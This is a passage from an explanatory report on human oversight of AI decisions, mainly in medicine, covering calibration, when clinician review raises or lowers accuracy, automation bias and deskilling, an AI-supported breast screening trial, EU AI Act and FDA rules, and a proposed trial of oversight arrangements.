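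Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination is harder to carry over to new tasks. In the study of scientific evidence, training improved calibration even in fields it had not covered, but improved discrimination only in those it had. For Damani and colleagues' model, discrimination was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar tasks (AUROC of 0.69 and 0.68), while calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The types of task may explain the difference. Judging evidence takes knowledge of the field, whereas Damani and colleagues' model faced tests that varied greatly in difficulty, so a level of confidence that suited one test was wrong for another.

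### A test on new conditions

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing calibration training with later correction, using the same model, data and computing budget. It also recommends testing on questions whose answers were not yet known when the model was trained. Most of the training experiments so far used small open models, so the comparison should include a leading model.

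In medicine, researchers could prepare four versions of one current model using records from the same group of hospitals: one uncorrected, one recalibrated, one trained with a Brier penalty, and one with both the penalty and recalibration. They would then test all four, without further changes, at other hospitals where disease rates differ, and at the original hospitals a year later. Each version would answer every question several times, to show whether agreement among its answers is a more reliable sign of accuracy than its stated confidence.

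The researchers should report calibration error and AUROC separately for each hospital, along with the error rate among answers whose confidence is high enough that a doctor would leave them unchecked. A method that kept this error rate below the agreed limit at every hospital would be ready for use without local adjustment. If it met the limit only after recalibration with local data, each hospital would have to collect its own outcomes before using it and keep checking them afterwards.

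The test should also measure how quickly a hospital could notice a failure. Suppose answers given at 90% confidence are now right only 80% of the time. A hospital would need confirmed outcomes for about 90 such answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A department that confirms 30 a month would take three months, and about 18 of the 90 answers would be wrong instead of the expected 9.

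## Whether human oversight improves the final decision

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews every answer. The doctor corrects 30 of the system's 100 errors but also overturns 45 (5%) of its right answers. The final decisions are right in 885 cases, so the review lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

The earlier formula for when review helps assumed a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors. If the doctor corrects a share c instead, and e is again the AI's error rate, review raises accuracy only when

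share of right answers overturned < c × e / (1 − e)

With e at 10% and c at 30%, the limit is 3.3%, or 30 of the 900 right answers.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 30 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 45 new ones were unnecessary follow-up tests, the review was worth having even though accuracy fell. More generally, it was worth having if the benefit of correcting an error is more than 1.5 times the harm of overturning a right answer.

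Real reviewers can do worse than the one in the example. The dermatology doctors who used CORA avoided about a third of its errors, but they gave wrong answers to about 10% of the questions it got right.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older types that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results.

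The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a figure of +0.53 means that a typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

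In both reviews, people performed better with AI help than without it. But on average, the combination performed worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The second row matters more for oversight, but the new evidence for it is more limited. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 review included AI alone, and they came from 54 experiments. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. A second AI system found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues say larger, independent checks are needed.

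In the 2024 review, the result depended on who was better at the task. When people did better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI did better, combining them produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both outcomes with the same design and equally accurate AI:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
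|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The bird results fit this, since to reach 90% accuracy people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases.

The hotel results are harder to interpret because two different patterns could produce the same 69%. In every 100 cases, people may have corrected none of the AI's errors and overturned 4 of its right answers, which would mean they are poor at finding errors. Or they may have corrected 10 errors and overturned 14 right answers, which would mean they find many errors but disagree too readily.

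The evidence from medicine is similar but less certain. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This is a milder result than the losses in the other reviews, since the doctors may have done no harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, the model's help raised scores by 4.9 percentage points. But a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from −32 to +41 points, so these two studies are a very poor guide to what another hospital would find. Language models also improved the quality of clinical notes, but about 26% to 36% of the notes or statements assessed still had factual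 errors.

A system designed for collaboration may avoid the loss. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 87%, 2 to 5 points above the clinicians who used it, and the differences could be due to chance. However, the AI's score came from only 30 answers to six cases, too few to rule out a modest loss.

### Missing errors and rejecting good advice

Automation bias makes reviewers correct too few of the AI's errors, and distrust makes them overturn too many of its right answers. The CORA results show that the same reviewer can do both. The trials with planted errors mainly measured the failure to correct errors.

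Training people to reject wrong AI advice can also make them reject more right advice. Suppose a course on automation bias makes the doctor in the opening example more sceptical. The doctor now corrects 40 errors instead of 30, but overturns 63 right answers (7%) instead of 45 (5%), so accuracy falls from 88.5% to 87.7%. The course would still look successful in a test that counted only the errors doctors caught.

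Showing people the AI's advice before they answer involves a similar trade-off. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The researchers think advice is more persuasive when it comes before a doctor has formed a view. If the AI is usually right, seeing its advice first raises the average score, but it could also make doctors more likely to accept the occasional serious error.

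A better remedy would help reviewers distinguish wrong answers from right ones, as the traffic-light warning was meant to do.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who catches errors today may catch fewer after years of relying on AI. The main example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on screen. According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay says researchers have already documented a loss of skill among doctors exposed to this kind of AI.

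Such a loss matters when the software is unavailable and when it is wrong. If the doctor in the opening example corrected only 20 errors instead of 30, accuracy after review would fall to 87.5%. Review would then make accuracy lower than the software's alone if the doctor overturned more than 2.2% of its right answers.

Doctors whose detection rate without AI has fallen may still find more growths with AI than they ever did without it, so the lower rate does not by itself show that patients are worse off. It does weaken the case for relying on the doctor as a safeguard. In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like loss of skill. For example, if doctors start using AI for their most difficult patients, the patients they examine without it will have fewer growths to find. Randomly choosing which examinations use AI would avoid this problem.

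Hospitals could try to preserve the skill by having doctors do some examinations without AI. If the AI finds growths that doctors miss, some could go undetected in these examinations, so a hospital would need to know how much practice is enough. Simulated cases or recorded examinations might provide some of that practice without putting patients at risk.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

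In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped them detect suspicious areas.

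| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the result met that criterion. The cancer news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

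The rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without it (about 340 versus 260), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93). Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless.

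A simplified example shows where the savings come from. Of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. One radiologist finds 70% of cancers, and a second finds half of those the first missed. The AI puts 1,000 scans in a high-risk group that contains 48 of the 60 cancers.

| | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every scan | 20,000 | 51 |
| Two read the high-risk scans, one reads the rest | 11,000 | about 49 |

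Choosing which scans get a second reading saves 45% of the work but leads to about two more missed cancers, so it cannot explain why detection rose in the Swedish trial. The radiologists there must also have read some scans better, perhaps because the software pointed to a suspicious area or because they knew the scan had a high score.

An AI error does less damage under this arrangement than when a doctor approves or rejects the AI's diagnosis. If the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, the scan doesn't get a second reading, but one radiologist still examines it. Automation bias is still possible, because the radiologist might look less carefully at a low-scoring scan.

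The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone. It therefore shows that results can improve on those of two radiologists when AI takes over much of the second one's work, but not that the remaining radiologist makes the results better than AI alone would.

### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

The doctor in the opening example could also review only the AI's 200 least confident answers and accept the rest. If these 200 include 60 of the AI's 100 errors, and the doctor corrects and overturns answers at the same rates as before, the doctor fixes 18 errors and overturns 7 of the 140 right answers. Accuracy rises to 91.1%, whereas it fell when the doctor reviewed every answer.

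The improvement depends on the AI's discrimination. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 answers would contain only 20 errors. The doctor would correct 6 of them but overturn 9 correct answers, so the review would again add more errors than it removed. Even with good discrimination, 40 errors remain among the 800 answers that nobody checks, which may be unacceptable if some could be fatal.

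The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports dividing the work between people and AI. Results were better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. But these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect.

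Another arrangement is to have doctors and AI judge separately and then combine their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because their different errors partly cancelled out. The gain depends on the answers being independent, and this arrangement takes more work than approving a single recommendation.

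### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine and in assessing people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems.

The European Commission's text sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from traits such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

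None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as those for lending and hiring, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

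Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the company that provides the AI. But a hospital or bank using the AI controls some of the main causes of that bias, such as workload and training. Another article requires these users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include helping those people stay aware of automation bias.

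They also see a risk of overcorrection. Because the Act mentions automation bias but not distrust of good advice, a provider may find it safest to encourage reviewers to reject too much. The hospital and its patients would then be harmed when doctors overturned correct answers.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without AI, as doctors often did in the Spanish experiment with simulated patients. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at records such as the time of each decision. If a loan officer approved 200 of an AI's refusals in ten minutes, that would be strong evidence that the officer had not reviewed them properly.

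Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. Suppose a company says its hiring software is fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, it fails the test because the ratio is only 75%. A human overseer may still judge that process fair, or judge a process that passes the test unfair, because European discrimination law depends on context and sets no fixed ratio. It would be hard to show that automation bias had distorted such a judgement.

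### The case against relying on oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight, and argues that most evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies can therefore do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let its makers and the agency using it shift blame to the person who approved its output. For example, a judge who follows a mistaken risk score may be blamed for an error the agency could have found before buying the software.

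Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates people's rights. Green does not want to replace human oversight with fully automated decisions.

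Article 14 of the AI Act says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers therefore have to check whether their measures work. On this reading, a warning about automation bias would not be enough if reviewers ignored it. But no court can have applied the rule to a high-risk system yet, and companies may treat it as a duty only to provide a notice.

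Another reply, made earlier, is that human oversight provides accountability, because a person can give reasons for a decision and change it. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement, but it does not follow that having a person approve every recommendation makes decisions more accurate.

Green's criticism of the evidence also needs qualification, because his paper predates modern chatbots and the bird experiment shows that people can correct many errors when they know the task well. His demand for evidence is still reasonable. The hotel-review experiment used the same design as the bird experiment and had the opposite result, so a regulator cannot assume that oversight which works for one task will work for another.

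### The US approach to clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support addresses the narrower question of which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt, nor is the time-critical software mentioned earlier.

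This condition covers what a doctor can review, but not how often doctors find the errors. In the CORA study, doctors could read the passages behind each answer and still accepted many wrong answers. A regulator could add a test in which typical users see a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and require the maker to report how many of each they accept.

### A trial of different kinds of oversight

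Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. Researchers testing when oversight helps should therefore choose their measures before the trial, including how much more weight to give a missed disease than an unnecessary test. Wang and colleagues recommend trials in ordinary care at several hospitals, with safety and errors as priority outcomes.

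Researchers could randomly assign patients to one of three arrangements. In the first, a doctor reviews every AI recommendation. In the second, a doctor reviews only low-confidence recommendations. This would be acceptable at first only for low-risk decisions. In the third, a doctor and the AI assess each case separately, and another doctor settles any disagreement.

The software would record the AI's answer before any doctor saw it. Researchers could then compare the final decision with what the AI alone would have decided for the same patient, without letting the AI decide anyone's care alone. They would report separately the AI errors that doctors corrected and the correct AI answers that doctors overturned. Follow-up would have to include patients whom both the doctor and the AI considered healthy, as the Swedish trial did by counting interval cancers.

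Comparing both decisions for the same patient also makes the trial much smaller. Researchers would need about 2,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 88.5% in the opening example, compared with about 13,400 in total if they used separate groups for AI alone and AI with review. Detecting the difference between reviewing everything (88.5%) and reviewing only doubtful answers (91.1%) would take about 2,100 patients in each group. All these numbers would be higher if a few doctors handled most of the cases.

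To measure loss of skill, the doctors would also assess a set of recorded cases without AI, once at the start and again after a year. Doctors at hospitals that had not yet introduced the AI would assess the same cases, to show how much scores change for other reasons.

Hospitals would need to repeat the comparison after major updates to the AI. A more accurate version makes fewer errors for reviewers to correct, so they can overturn fewer right answers before their review makes decisions less accurate overall.
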